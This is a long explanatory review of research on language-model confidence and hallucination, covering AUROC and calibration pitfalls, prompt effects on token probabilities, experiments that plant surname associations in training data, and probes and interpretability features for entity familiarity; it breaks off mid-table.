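*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives an example of a confidence score that separates an easy question from a hard one but can't separate right from wrong answers to the same question. A model answers two questions ten times each. It gets the first right nine times, and all ten answers have a confidence of 1. It gets the second right once, and all ten answers have a confidence of 0. AUROC is 0.9 over all 20 answers, but 0.5 for either question alone, because right and wrong answers to the same question have the same confidence.

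Changing the decoding method also amounts to choosing between answers to the same question. If $p(s)$ is the probability of answer $s$, power sampling draws answers from

$$p_\alpha(s) = \frac{p(s)^\alpha}{\sum_{s'} p(s')^\alpha}$$

where a larger $\alpha$ puts more weight on answers that were already likely. Let $f(s)$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so that its average is the model's accuracy on this question. Zenn and Geiping point out that

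$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_\alpha}[f(s)] = \text{Cov}_{p_\alpha}\bigl(f(s),\, \ln p(s)\bigr)$$

Accuracy therefore rises with $\alpha$ only if the right answers to that particular question tend to be more probable than the wrong ones.

Suppose a question has three possible answers, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With $\alpha = 2$, these become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. Accuracy on the question rises from 50% to 66% if the first answer is right, but falls from 30% to 24% if the second is right. Across a benchmark, the method raises accuracy on some questions and lowers it on others. In the experiments, the relation between probability and correctness among a question's 32 answers tended to be more positive when more of them were right, though this varied widely.

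In majority voting, a model answers a question several times and returns the most common answer. With low-temperature sampling, giving extra weight to the more probable answers often did worse than counting every vote equally.

Zenn and Geiping found no complete decoding method that reliably beat low-temperature sampling on all the benchmarks, even after they used the answer key to pick the best setting for each method. Their abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, is more favourable to power sampling. They write there that it often produces answers that are both more probable and more often correct than the baseline's, whereas beam search and best-of-N often raise probability and lower correctness. The full paper also reports gains in both probability and correctness, especially on MATH500, but they do not extend consistently to the other benchmarks.

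The study also provides little evidence about models that reason at length. Zenn and Geiping limited responses to 3,072 tokens to keep the cost down. When they switched on Qwen3's thinking mode, many responses reached the limit before giving an answer.

### The same answer with a different probability

Kim and Kang measured how much an answer's probability depends on the text before it. They gave each of five open post-trained models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, questions from four datasets. The prompt asked for a short guess and the probability that it was right. They left each answer, its stated confidence and whether it was marked right or wrong unchanged, and computed the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities after different preceding texts.

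| Confidence score | Average score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.149 | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.308 |
| Stated confidence | | 0.702 | 0.433 |

AUROC was higher after the original prompt in all 20 combinations, so changing the preceding text reordered the answers as well as raising their probabilities. The average ECE hardly changed, but this is misleading because the errors mostly switched direction. Token probabilities were too low on average in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question, and too high in all 20 after the original prompt.

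Whether stated confidence or token probability ranks answers better also depends on the choice of text. Stated confidence, at 0.702, ranks them better than token probability after the bare question but worse than token probability after the original prompt. Earlier studies disagree about which is better, and Kim and Kang note that those studies computed token probabilities in different contexts and that some did not specify the context.

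Most of the difference came from the instruction to give only a short guess. In one series of tests, adding this instruction raised the AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722. Also asking for a probability did little to improve the ranking. A likely explanation is that a chat model often answers a bare question with a full sentence. A one-word answer then has a low probability whether it is right or wrong, so the score partly measures how natural the format is.

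Kim and Kang also tested the effect of computing the probability of the reference answer instead of the model's own answer, a mistake some studies might make. With the original prompt, this inflated the average AUROC from 0.757 to 0.783. A model tends to give the reference answer a high probability when its own answer matches it, so the score uses information from the answer key that nobody would have in practice.

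An AUROC or ECE value depends on the prompt and the scoring procedure as well as the model. A study that reports either one needs to give the full prompt, the method for combining token probabilities, and the rule for marking answers correct. Without these details, readers can't tell whether a difference between two studies comes from the models or the measurement.

The effect varies by model and question format. It was at least as large in four bigger models, one of them with 72 billion parameters, but when Kim and Kang tested base models, AUROC rose in only 9 of 20 combinations. With multiple-choice questions, the average change in AUROC was only 0.043. Both prompts in that comparison included an instruction to answer with just a letter, and one also included a request for a probability. Multiple-choice results like those of Plaut and colleagues are therefore probably less sensitive to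 the prompt than results on free-text answers.

### Certain answers about chance events

A model can also assign a high probability to a token when there is no single right answer. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) asked GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model to simulate ten chance events, such as flipping a coin, rolling a die or picking a playing card. They worded the prompts both with and without terms such as "fair" or "at random", and ran each prompt five times.

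When asked to simulate random events, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek always gave possible outcomes, but their token probabilities were far from the true odds. For a coin flip, both models always answered "heads", with a probability of nearly 1. GPT-4.1 rolled a 4 every time, with a probability of 0.96 instead of one in six, and asking for a fair die reduced this only to 0.92. When asked for a random card, DeepSeek always picked the seven of hearts, with a probability of 0.994, although the chance of drawing any particular card is 0.019. The models could still explain the correct odds in conversation. Their token probabilities may instead reflect how people write, since texts about coin flips may mention heads more often than tails.

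The test is small, and since no reply was wrong, it cannot show whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. It does show that a token probability of nearly 1 does not necessarily mean the model has ruled out the alternatives. The probability of the token "heads" does not measure the odds that a coin will land heads.

### Question difficulty and knowledge of errors

On questions with one right answer, a model can get a high AUROC because it is less confident on hard questions in general, or because it is less confident when the particular answer it gives is wrong. An ordinary benchmark score combines the two effects.

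*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) shows that difficulty can matter a lot. Seven open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters answered human-translated multiple-choice questions in English and 16 African languages. Token probability predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages, where the models were about half as accurate.

When Grimbly discarded right English answers at random until accuracy matched, the gap stayed the same, so the lower share of right answers did not itself cause it. The gap depended on which questions remained. Grimbly ranked the English questions by how often more than 5,000 other models had got them wrong. On the hardest tenth, the AUROC was only 0.54. Accuracy there was also not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and no confidence score can identify a lucky guess. Much of the 0.82 AUROC on the full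 set therefore came from telling easy questions from hard ones.

The size of the language gap depends on how a study allows for this. In the figures below, Grimbly measured difficulty by the errors of the other models in the study:

| Questions compared | African minus English AUROC |
|---|---|
| All questions | −0.216 |
| All African questions, and English questions hard enough to match African accuracy | +0.024 |
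| The same hard questions in both languages | −0.062 |
| Questions grouped by their difficulty in English | −0.157 |

Confidence appears to work equally well in both settings in the second row because that row compares all the African questions with English questions on which confidence also ranks answers poorly. Most of the gap remains in the last row, but the models still got more of the African questions wrong at almost every level of English difficulty, and a question's difficulty in English was only a rough guide to its difficulty in the other languages. Grimbly therefore doesn't establish whether the models are worse at detecting their errors in African languages or the questions are simply harder for them.

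Whatever its cause, the weaker ranking sharply limits how many questions a model can answer at a given error rate. Grimbly calculated what share of the questions in African languages a model could answer, starting with the answers it was most confident in, without exceeding its own error rate in English. The average was 7.6%, compared with 50.8% if the same answers had been ranked perfectly, with every correct answer above every wrong one. Recalibration cut the calibration error from 0.43 to about 0.05 but left this share almost unchanged, because it did not change the order of the answers.

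Benchmark correlations support using token probability to pick out the questions a model is more likely to get wrong, provided that later questions and prompts resemble those in the test. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether the question or the answer causes the low confidence. But adding very easy questions to a benchmark can raise the AUROC without any change in the model, so a high AUROC is not enough to show that a model can recognise its own mistakes.

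*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* proposes two measures. One tests whether confidence is higher on questions that the model answers correctly more often. The other holds difficulty constant by computing AUROC among repeated answers to the same question, then averaging over questions. This second measure is closer to a test of whether the model can recognise a particular mistake, but it can be computed only for questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, so it excludes every question that the model gets wrong each time.

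## Experiments that plant misleading associations in training data

Benchmarks can identify confident wrong answers but rarely explain them, because outsiders usually don't know what was in the model's training data. Some researchers therefore write the training text themselves. They plant a misleading pattern in biographies of invented people and measure how the model's confidence changes as the pattern gets stronger.

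### Association and relation

Two things are statistically associated if they appear together more often than they would by chance. A factual question usually asks about a more specific relation, such as "was born in" or "is the capital of". Texts about Canada may well mention Toronto more often than Ottawa, but Ottawa is the capital.

The association and the relation often lead to the same answer. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The model may have learned where Lindgren was born, or only that people with Swedish-sounding names tend to be born in Sweden.

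The probability of "Sweden" doesn't show whether the model remembers Lindgren's birthplace or is guessing from the name, because everything the network has learned about the name feeds into a single score for that token. If 95% of the people with such names in the training text were born in Sweden, the probability that minimises log loss for a stranger with a Swedish name is 0.95. A model with an imperfect memory of Lindgren's biography could also give 0.95. The difference matters for someone with a Swedish name who was born in Brazil, because a guess from the name would be wrong.

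A model may also answer correctly without recalling the fact. Earlier researchers had studied how models recall facts using 1,209 correct completions by GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. Saynova and colleagues judged that 510 of these probably relied on surface cues, such as the form of a name. They also asked three models about invented people, whose details no model can have memorised. The models still produced thousands of completions that ranked among their top three candidates for at least five rewordings of the question.

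For some tasks, users want an answer based on association. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) describes a method in which a language model predicts a person's nationality from their name by recalling people it associates with the name and basing its best guess on them. A guess about the most likely nationality can be good even if the person turns out to be an exception.

### Whether a relation is more than statistics

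A language model learns both surname associations and relations such as "was born in" as statistical patterns, through next-token prediction, but the two kinds of pattern depend on different parts of the question. A surname association depends only on the surname, while knowledge of a person's birthplace depends on the full name and on what the question asks. An experimenter can change one part of the question and check whether the answer changes as it should.

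Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) ran several tests of this kind in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*. They trained existing models on invented facts, for example, that Copperton is the capital of Andoria and is famous for its lions. One version of the text stated each fact directly in ten different wordings. The other referred to the answer only indirectly. It might state that London is colored red, Paris green and Rome blue, and then that the capital of France is colored green. London, Paris and Rome appear equally often with France in such a passage, so counting which words occur together doesn't identify the capital.

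| Test of Llama 3 8B | Accuracy after direct statements | Accuracy after indirect references |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple choice | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Reversed question ("Which city is famous for its lion?") | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Comparison that needs common sense | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| Question that combines two facts | 38.8% | 92.5% |

Models trained on either version answered every direct question correctly, so accuracy on those questions could not have revealed the difference. The difference appeared with negation, where models trained on the direct statements gave the capital's name about the same probability after "is not" as after "is".

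These results partly support the objection, because ordinary next-token training taught the relation once the text contained no easier pattern to learn. They also show that the distinction has testable consequences. But the experiment added only a few dozen facts to already trained models, and common facts appear in far more varied ways in pretraining data.

A simple way to test a model's confidence about someone's birthplace is to keep the surname and change another part of the name. The confidence should fall if it came from information about that person, but hardly change if it came from the surname.

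### Early evidence from word counts

Researchers looked for associations that already existed in training data before anyone planted new ones to study confidence. In *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Kang and Choi (2023) used GPT-J and three smaller models, whose training text is public. They counted how many documents in that text mentioned both the subject of a question and each possible answer.

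In 38% of GPT-J's errors, its wrong answer appeared with the subject more often than the right answer did. For example, it said a Tim Mitchell was born in London, which appeared with his name in 246 documents, instead of Detroit, which appeared with it in 19. Among the facts whose subject and right answer appeared together least, this was true of 95% of errors. The 95% figure is less striking than it looks, because almost any plausible wrong answer will appear with the subject more often than a right answer that hardly ever does.

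When Kang and Choi limited the choice to answers of the right type, picking the one that shared the most documents with the subject was right about 60% of the time, as often as GPT-J. Larger models, including GPT-4, were still less accurate when the subject and answer rarely appeared together, and so were models trained further on factual questions. Removing the most strongly associated examples from that further training helped the models memorise rare facts in the training set but made little difference on rare facts outside it.

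The study measured accuracy, not confidence, and rare facts may be hard for other reasons. An experimenter can isolate the effect of an association only by changing its strength and keeping everything else the same.

### Surnames that predict birthplaces

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) planted misleading associations in training data about 20,000 invented people. Each person had a first, middle and last name and six attributes: date of birth, birth city, university, major, employer and the employer's city. The researchers tied surnames to attributes with a strength $\rho$ between 0 and 1. A person had the value assigned to their surname with probability $\rho$. Otherwise, the researchers drew the value at random from all the possible ones.

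They trained small models similar to GPT-2 on biographies of 10,000 of these people, with 50 differently worded texts for each, and then on questions and answers covering half of them. The biographies contained no errors, so false training text could not explain any wrong answers.

The theorem on facts that appear only once, by Kalai and colleagues, assumed that nothing links one person's birthday to another's. Under that assumption, a calibrated model spreads its probability thinly when it doesn't know the answer. Surnames that predict birthplaces remove that protection. Suppose there are 100 possible cities and $\rho = 0.9$. For a person who is not in the training text, the city tied to the surname has a probability of

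$$0.9 + \frac{0.1}{100} = 0.901$$

The second term accounts for random draws that land on the same city. Each of the other 99 cities has a probability of 0.001. A model that has learned the pattern perfectly and has no other information about the person should therefore give its best guess a probability of 0.901.

The model's confidence of 0.901 is calibrated, because about 901 of every 1,000 such people were born in the city tied to their surname. But the model gives all 1,000 guesses the same confidence, which therefore can't identify the 99 or so exceptions. Better calibration or a larger network wouldn't help, because nothing in the question indicates who is an exception.

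The next table adds 1,000 people whose birthplaces the model has memorised, all answered correctly with a confidence of 0.99.

| $\rho$ | Confidence in a guess | Wrong guesses per 1,000 unknown people | AUROC, unknown people only | AUROC, known and unknown people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 990 | 0.50 | 0.995 |
| 0.5 | 0.505 | 495 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 0.901 | 99 | 0.50 | 0.76 |

As the association gets stronger, the model makes fewer errors, but they become harder to detect. Whether the association does more good than harm depends on the questions. If the questions are about typical people, 90% of the guesses will be right, but the same model would look badly overconfident on a set of questions with many exceptions.

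### How the detection methods performed

Wang and colleagues compared five ways of detecting made-up answers. Three used token probabilities. One was perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and the other two measured how widely the model spread its probability over possible tokens. The fourth used the model's attention, the mechanism that combines information from different positions in the text. The fifth was a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent the text inside the model.

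The main test used 2,000 people from the training biographies and new people created by changing their middle names. The models had to give each person's birthplace, and the detectors had to separate answers about the original people from answers about the altered copies. Some methods worked well when $\rho$ was 0, but AUROC fell sharply as $\rho$ rose, and most methods failed at 0.9. The models also gave the answer tied to the surname more and more often for people they had never seen, which is consistent with relying on the planted pattern.

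AUROC also fell when the researchers added the invented biographies to the training of SmolLM2, an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters. In that test, the unknown people had entirely new names. In another experiment, the researchers tied a particular template for wording questions to one attribute, a person's profession. Perplexity had an AUROC of about 1 without this link but performed far worse when the link was strong.

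These tests measure whether a model's signals distinguish people it has read about from people it hasn't, not whether its right guesses about unknown people have higher confidence than its wrong ones. The tests count every answer about an invented copy as a hallucination, even though a guess based on the surname would usually be right for a new person from the same population.

An ideal model could still pass the main test at $\rho = 0.9$, because its confidence would be 0.99 for known people and 0.901 for unknown ones. The low AUROC is therefore an experimental finding about trained networks, not a consequence of the surname calculation. In these networks, the gap in confidence between remembering a person and guessing from the surname became too small or too irregular to detect.

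### Training the model to say "I don't know"

Wang and colleagues also tried refusal training, which trains a model to reply "I don't know" to questions about people who don't appear in its earlier training data. They then tested the model on 5,000 known people and 5,000 unknown people, with a similar mix of names in each group.

With stronger associations, the models refused fewer questions about unknown people and also answered fewer questions about known people correctly. Almost all of the lost accuracy came from refusing questions about people the models had read about, not from giving wrong answers. So the models had become worse at telling known people from unknown ones, rather than just more willing to answer. Training the models to refuse questions about some attributes of unknown people also did not make them refuse questions about other attributes. A model trained to refuse questions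 about unknown people's employers, for instance, might still answer questions about their birthplaces.

Larger models did no better across a range of roughly 100 million to 1 billion parameters. Even the largest of these is tiny by current standards, and a much larger model might recognise known people more reliably. But it still couldn't identify the exceptions among unknown people, because a name doesn't contain that information.

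### The theorem and its assumptions

Wang and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified setting, any model that generalises well must be confident about cases like these. They replace the language model with kernel regression, which predicts a new point's label from the labels of training points, giving more weight to points similar to the new one. The points lie on a sphere and have labels of +1 or −1.

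In some regions of the sphere, 99% of the points have the same label, just as most people with a certain surname might come from the same city. In another region the labels are random, so a model can only memorise them. The model outputs a number, and that number's distance from zero serves as the model's confidence.

The theorem covers models that reproduce every training label exactly and still predict well on new points. With enough training data, their confidence on new points is very likely to be close to 0 in the coin-flip region and to approach 0.98 in the regions with a strong pattern. A detector that flags answers below a fixed threshold, such as 0.9, will therefore miss new points in the patterned regions. New points are easy to detect with a model that memorises each training point and outputs zero everywhere else, but such a model has learned no patterns.

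The value 0.98 is the average label in a patterned region, $0.99 - 0.01$. The model is confident because its guess there is right 99% of the time, as in the surname calculation. The theorem does not cover thresholds between 0.98 and 1. Since the model outputs exactly +1 or −1 on its training points, such a threshold could in principle separate most new points from memorised ones, but it could not separate right guesses from wrong ones.

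The proof also assumes that the training points are spread at random over the sphere and that the true pattern is smooth enough for the kernel to represent. In addition, either the number of dimensions must grow in a certain proportion to the data, or the kernel must have a narrow spike added to it. The result applies to neural networks only when they are so wide that training makes them behave like kernel regression. Real language models have limited width and learn by predicting tokens, so the theorem is better read as an explanation of the mechanism than as a proof about them.

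### The test on real questions

Because nobody controls the associations in a commercial model's training text, Wang and colleagues applied a measurable substitute to SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that Kalai and colleagues also used. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B.

Each model answered every question ten times, and its most common answer became its main one. The researchers then extracted the people, places and other entities from the question and from that answer, and measured how often they shared Wikipedia articles:

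$$J = \frac{\text{articles that mention both}}{\text{articles that mention at least one}}$$

If 20 articles mention both and 200 mention at least one, $J$ is 0.1. The researchers sorted the questions into five groups by $J$. Average stated confidence and sampling agreement were higher in groups with more overlap. The researchers also tested the detection methods on the two open models, gpt-oss and Qwen3. All the methods got steadily worse as overlap increased, and in the highest group most were barely better than chance.

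One of their examples is a question about which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The model answered the Association for Computing Machinery, but the right answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The overlap between "computer scientist" and the wrong society was 0.0785, about eight times the 0.0099 for the right one. Adve's name also had more overlap with the wrong society (0.0006 compared with 0.0002), so even a count specific to her would have favoured the wrong answer. Such a count doesn't record which society elected whom in which year.

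Shared articles are a weak proxy for a misleading association. Paris and France share many articles, and "Paris" is the right answer to a question about the capital of France. High overlap can therefore mean that a fact is well documented, in which case confidence should be high. The calculation also uses the model's own answer, so the groups differ in the model's answers as well as in the questions. A rise in average confidence would not be a problem by itself if accuracy rose equally fast.

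The weaker detection is better evidence, because AUROC doesn't automatically fall when accuracy changes. But the groups may differ in subject and difficulty, which can change AUROC, as Grimbly's comparison of languages showed. Wikipedia is also only a small part of these models' training data. We would expect the SimpleQA results if the mechanism from the invented biographies also operates in large models, but the results don't establish it as the cause.

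### When the model knows the deciding fact

In the surname experiment, the model has to guess because it has never read about the person. Two papers from 2026 study a different failure, in which a model can state the relevant facts but still follows an association. For *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that broadly fits both scientists, then a fact that rules one out, and asks which scientist is being described. The researchers also asked about the deciding facts separately.

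Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a low reasoning setting, chose wrongly on 23.9% of the questions. In 61% of those errors, it had answered both separate questions correctly. More reasoning cut the error rate to 6.2%. With both scientists' profiles in the prompt, the error rate was only 0.2% even on the low setting. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 also made errors after answering both separate questions correctly. Gemini's overall error rate was only about 3%, but it had helped write the questions, which may have given it an advantage.

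All the models made fewer mistakes when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, so a simple preference for famous names doesn't explain the errors. Hu and colleagues suggest that the misleading associations are between a scientist and a particular award, institution or field. They could not inspect the training data, so they don't claim that word frequency caused any particular error.

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, tested the cause more directly by planting associations in training data. They created 50 pairs of fictional people who shared four facts and differed in a fifth, then trained three existing models on text that mentioned one of the shared facts more often for one person than for the other. The models favoured the person mentioned more often with that fact, and this preference grew as the imbalance increased. The effect was nearly nine times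 as large in Ministral-3 as in Llama-3.2.

The usual signals were poor at detecting errors on the scientist questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, on questions where it had learned the deciding facts, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.518, and the best of three methods based on the model's internal activity reached 0.730. Tong and colleagues reached 0.910 with a method that doesn't rely on confidence alone. It finds a phrase in the question that strongly affects the choice between two answers, removes it, and measures how the remaining phrases affect the choice. If a misleading phrase caused an error, the deciding fact often determines the choice once that phrase is removed. If the original answer was right, removing the phrase it depended on usually leaves neither answer clearly favored.

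The size of the first change is not enough to tell right answers from wrong ones, because right answers depended on single phrases at least as strongly as wrong ones did. The method also needs a second candidate answer, many extra runs of the model and a classifier trained on answers already marked right or wrong. The method's AUROC was 0.794 on all the scientist questions, including those where the model lacked the facts, and 0.747 on a set of school maths problems.

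So errors caused by associations are sometimes detectable, if the model has the right information and something in the question can bring it out. For a person the model doesn't know, whose birthplace breaks the surname pattern, removing the surname could show that the guess depended on it, but not whether the guess was wrong.

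## What a model's internal activity tracks

A model's internal activity might differ depending on whether it remembers a person's birthplace or guesses it from the surname, even though token probability doesn't show which it did. Researchers have therefore searched models' hidden states for signs of error.

### Reading and changing hidden states

Every token has its own hidden state, a list of numbers that each layer updates by adding two terms:

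$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $h_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $\ell$. The attention term $a_i^{\ell}$ brings in information from earlier tokens, and $m_i^{\ell}$ comes from a small network, called an MLP, that works on one token at a time. The last token's hidden state after the final layer determines the probabilities for the next token.

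To predict correctness from a hidden state, the simplest kind of probe multiplies each number in it by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Researchers fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on answers already marked right or wrong, then test the probe on new ones. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain information correlated with correctness. It doesn't show that the model uses this information, or that the information is about the answer rather than, say, the topic of the question.

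To find out what the model uses, researchers change something inside it and check whether the output changes. They can block attention between two tokens, replace a hidden state with one from a different prompt, or steer the model by adding a fixed set of numbers to a hidden state.

### How a model recalls a fact

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues used such interventions on GPT-2 and GPT-J and found three steps in how a model completes a sentence like "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple".

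In the early layers, the hidden state of the subject's last token accumulates information about the subject. When the researchers converted this hidden state into vocabulary tokens, the top results for "Iron Man" in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Information about the relation, here "is owned by", then reaches the last token of the prompt. Finally, in the middle and upper layers, attention from that last token extracts the matching attribute from the subject's hidden state. Blocking that attention cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%.

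The details vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than the MLPs to the information held at the subject's last token. Geva and colleagues studied only questions that the models answered correctly, so their work does not show whether wrong answers arise in the same way.

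### Wrong answers that resemble recall

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that some wrong answers depend strongly on what the model has learned about the subject. The paper calls these associated hallucinations. For example, "Barack Obama" often appears near "Chicago", so a model might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu". The paper adds that the same association can produce a correct answer, but its example, that Obama studied in Chicago, is wrong. He taught law there. An unassociated hallucination has no such link to the subject. A model that knows nothing about a Brenda Johnston might say she was born in Portland simply because Portland is a city.

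These names only illustrate the idea. The researchers asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, both base models, for people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates. They left out facts such as citizenship, which a model can often guess from the form of a name.

To sort the wrong answers, they blocked attention to the subject's tokens and measured how far the probabilities for the next token moved. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

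$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{m_k} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k q_k \ln\frac{q_k}{m_k}$$

Here $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the probabilities of token $k$ before and after blocking, and $m_k$ is their average. The divergence is 0 if blocking changes nothing. If all other tokens count as one alternative, a fall in an answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.37, and a fall from 0.3 to 0.2 gives less than 0.01. A wrong answer counted as associated if its divergence was above the average for right answers, and as unassociated otherwise.

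| Answers to 12,293 queries | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |

In Llama, the hidden states for associated hallucinations resembled those for correct answers. By layer 25, the average similarity between different queries' hidden states at the last token had fallen to about 0.2 in both groups, where 1 means pointing in the same direction. For unassociated hallucinations, it was still about 0.5. Those hidden states received little information about the subject, so they mostly reflected the wording that the prompts shared.

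Cheang and colleagues then tested how well various signals separated right answers from each kind of error. The first three rows below are probes.

| Signal in Llama 3 8B | AUROC, associated | AUROC, unassociated |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Hidden state of the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
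| Popularity of the subject on Wikipedia | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Agreement among five sampled answers was no better than the best probe at detecting hallucinations, with an AUROC of 0.62 for associated hallucinations and 0.84 for unassociated ones.

A study that pooled all the errors could miss this contrast. Associated hallucinations were only 16% of Llama's errors, so the AUROC of token probability over all errors would be about 0.16 × 0.49 + 0.84 × 0.86, or 0.80. That looks respectable, even though token probability doesn't help detect about one error in six. Associated hallucinations also made up a much larger share of errors for the people users are likely to ask about, at 29% for the most popular subjects compared with about 1% for the least popular.

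The researchers also trained Llama to refuse 1,000 queries that had led to unassociated hallucinations and to keep its answers to 1,000 it had got right. It then refused 82% of new queries of the unassociated kind. But it also refused 28% of the associated kind and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly, which are nearly the same rate. When they trained it on associated hallucinations instead, it refused only 33% of new queries of that kind.

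### How far the labels decide the result

The labelling is partly circular. Associated hallucinations are defined as the errors that depend on attention to the subject, so the definition guarantees that attention to the subject matters for them. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that corrupting the hidden state of the subject or of the last token also had similar effects on correct answers and associated hallucinations, and they hadn't used those interventions to assign the labels.

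That reply helps only a little, because all three interventions act on the same route. If an answer depends on information passing from the subject to the last token, damaging either end of that route should also change the answer.

The labels may also explain part of the low AUROC for token probability. As the example with 0.9 and 0.3 shows, a probability that starts low can't fall as far when attention is blocked. The threshold therefore tends to select wrong answers that the model gave with confidence, and confidence can hardly separate these from right answers. The result for probes is more informative because a hidden state contains far more than the size of this shift, so a probe could in principle have found some other sign of error.

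A large shift shows that the answer depended on the subject, but not what caused the error. In the experiments that planted a misleading association in the training text, that association was the cause. In other cases, a similar association could be responsible, but the model might also have stored a wrong fact about the person, or stored the right one and failed to produce it.

Both models are small by current standards, and all the queries call for a short completion. The study doesn't cover stated confidence, long answers or models that reason before answering.

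### A signal for familiar names

Post-trained models decline some questions, and they seem to do so partly because of an internal signal for whether a name is familiar. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for this signal in Google's Gemma 2 with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states into many features, few of which are active at once. Some features were active almost only on names the model could recall facts about, and others almost only on names it couldn't. These features worked across basketball players, films, songs and cities.

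When the researchers strengthened the feature for unknown names, the 2-billion-parameter chat model refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and it could also refuse a question about a famous player. Strengthening the feature for known names made the model invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The researchers had found both features in the base model, so post-training apparently repurposed an existing signal.

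Anthropic's researchers (2025), writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The name Michael Batkin is unfamiliar to the model, and when the researchers asked which sport he plays, it replied that it couldn't find a record of him. They found that the chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, so the model declines to answer by default. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppress that group, and the model replies "Basketball".

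When the researchers activated the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport. Suppressing them in the Jordan prompt sometimes produced replies such as "Underspecified". But activating the features for unknown names wasn't enough to make the model refuse to answer the Jordan question, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

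One of their examples shows how the mechanism can produce a wrong answer. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. Some of the known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they prevented a refusal. Suppressing them strongly enough made the model refuse. The model answered because it recognised Karpathy's name, even though it couldn't name one of his papers.

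This fits the findings of Cheang and colleagues well. A familiarity signal can catch an invented answer about a person unfamiliar to the model, but not when the person is familiar and the model lacks the requested fact. This is only one case, however, and nobody has shown how often known-entity features explain confident errors in large models.

A model's internal activity can also distinguish familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones without the model refusing to answer about the unfamiliar ones. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) describes tests of the Polish Bielik models on real and invented athletes. The models' activity separated known athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, yet the models refused only twice and hedged once in 2,520 answers. Given the same prompts, Gemma-4-12B refused in all five attempts for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, but also for 7 of the 42 known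 ones. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), steering Gemma-4-12B towards "unfamiliar" raised its refusal rate for well-known athletes to 100%, and steering it the other way lowered the rate for unknown and invented ones to zero.

### Confidence when difficulty stays fixed

Other work shows that a model's output scores can contain information about whether a particular answer is right. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) held question difficulty fixed, which most benchmark studies don't do. They asked models that accept images to make simple choices, such as which of two patches has the higher contrast. At each level of difficulty, they made many images that differed only in irrelevant details.

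The study's confidence score is the gap between the scores, or logits, of the two answer tokens. With only two options, this gap is the token probability in another form, so the study is about the model's output, not its hidden states.

They compared the gap with a standard model of decisions from neuroscience. The evidence for the right answer has a strength $\Delta$, random noise $\varepsilon$ changes it, and the choice depends on the total:

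$$d = \Delta + \varepsilon$$

The choice is right if $d$ is positive, and the confidence is the distance of $d$ from zero. When the evidence is strong, noise rarely reverses the choice, and when it does, $d$ is usually only just below zero. Errors on easy questions should therefore have especially low confidence. The first two rows below give the averages for noise with a standard deviation of 1.

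| Evidence | Error rate | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
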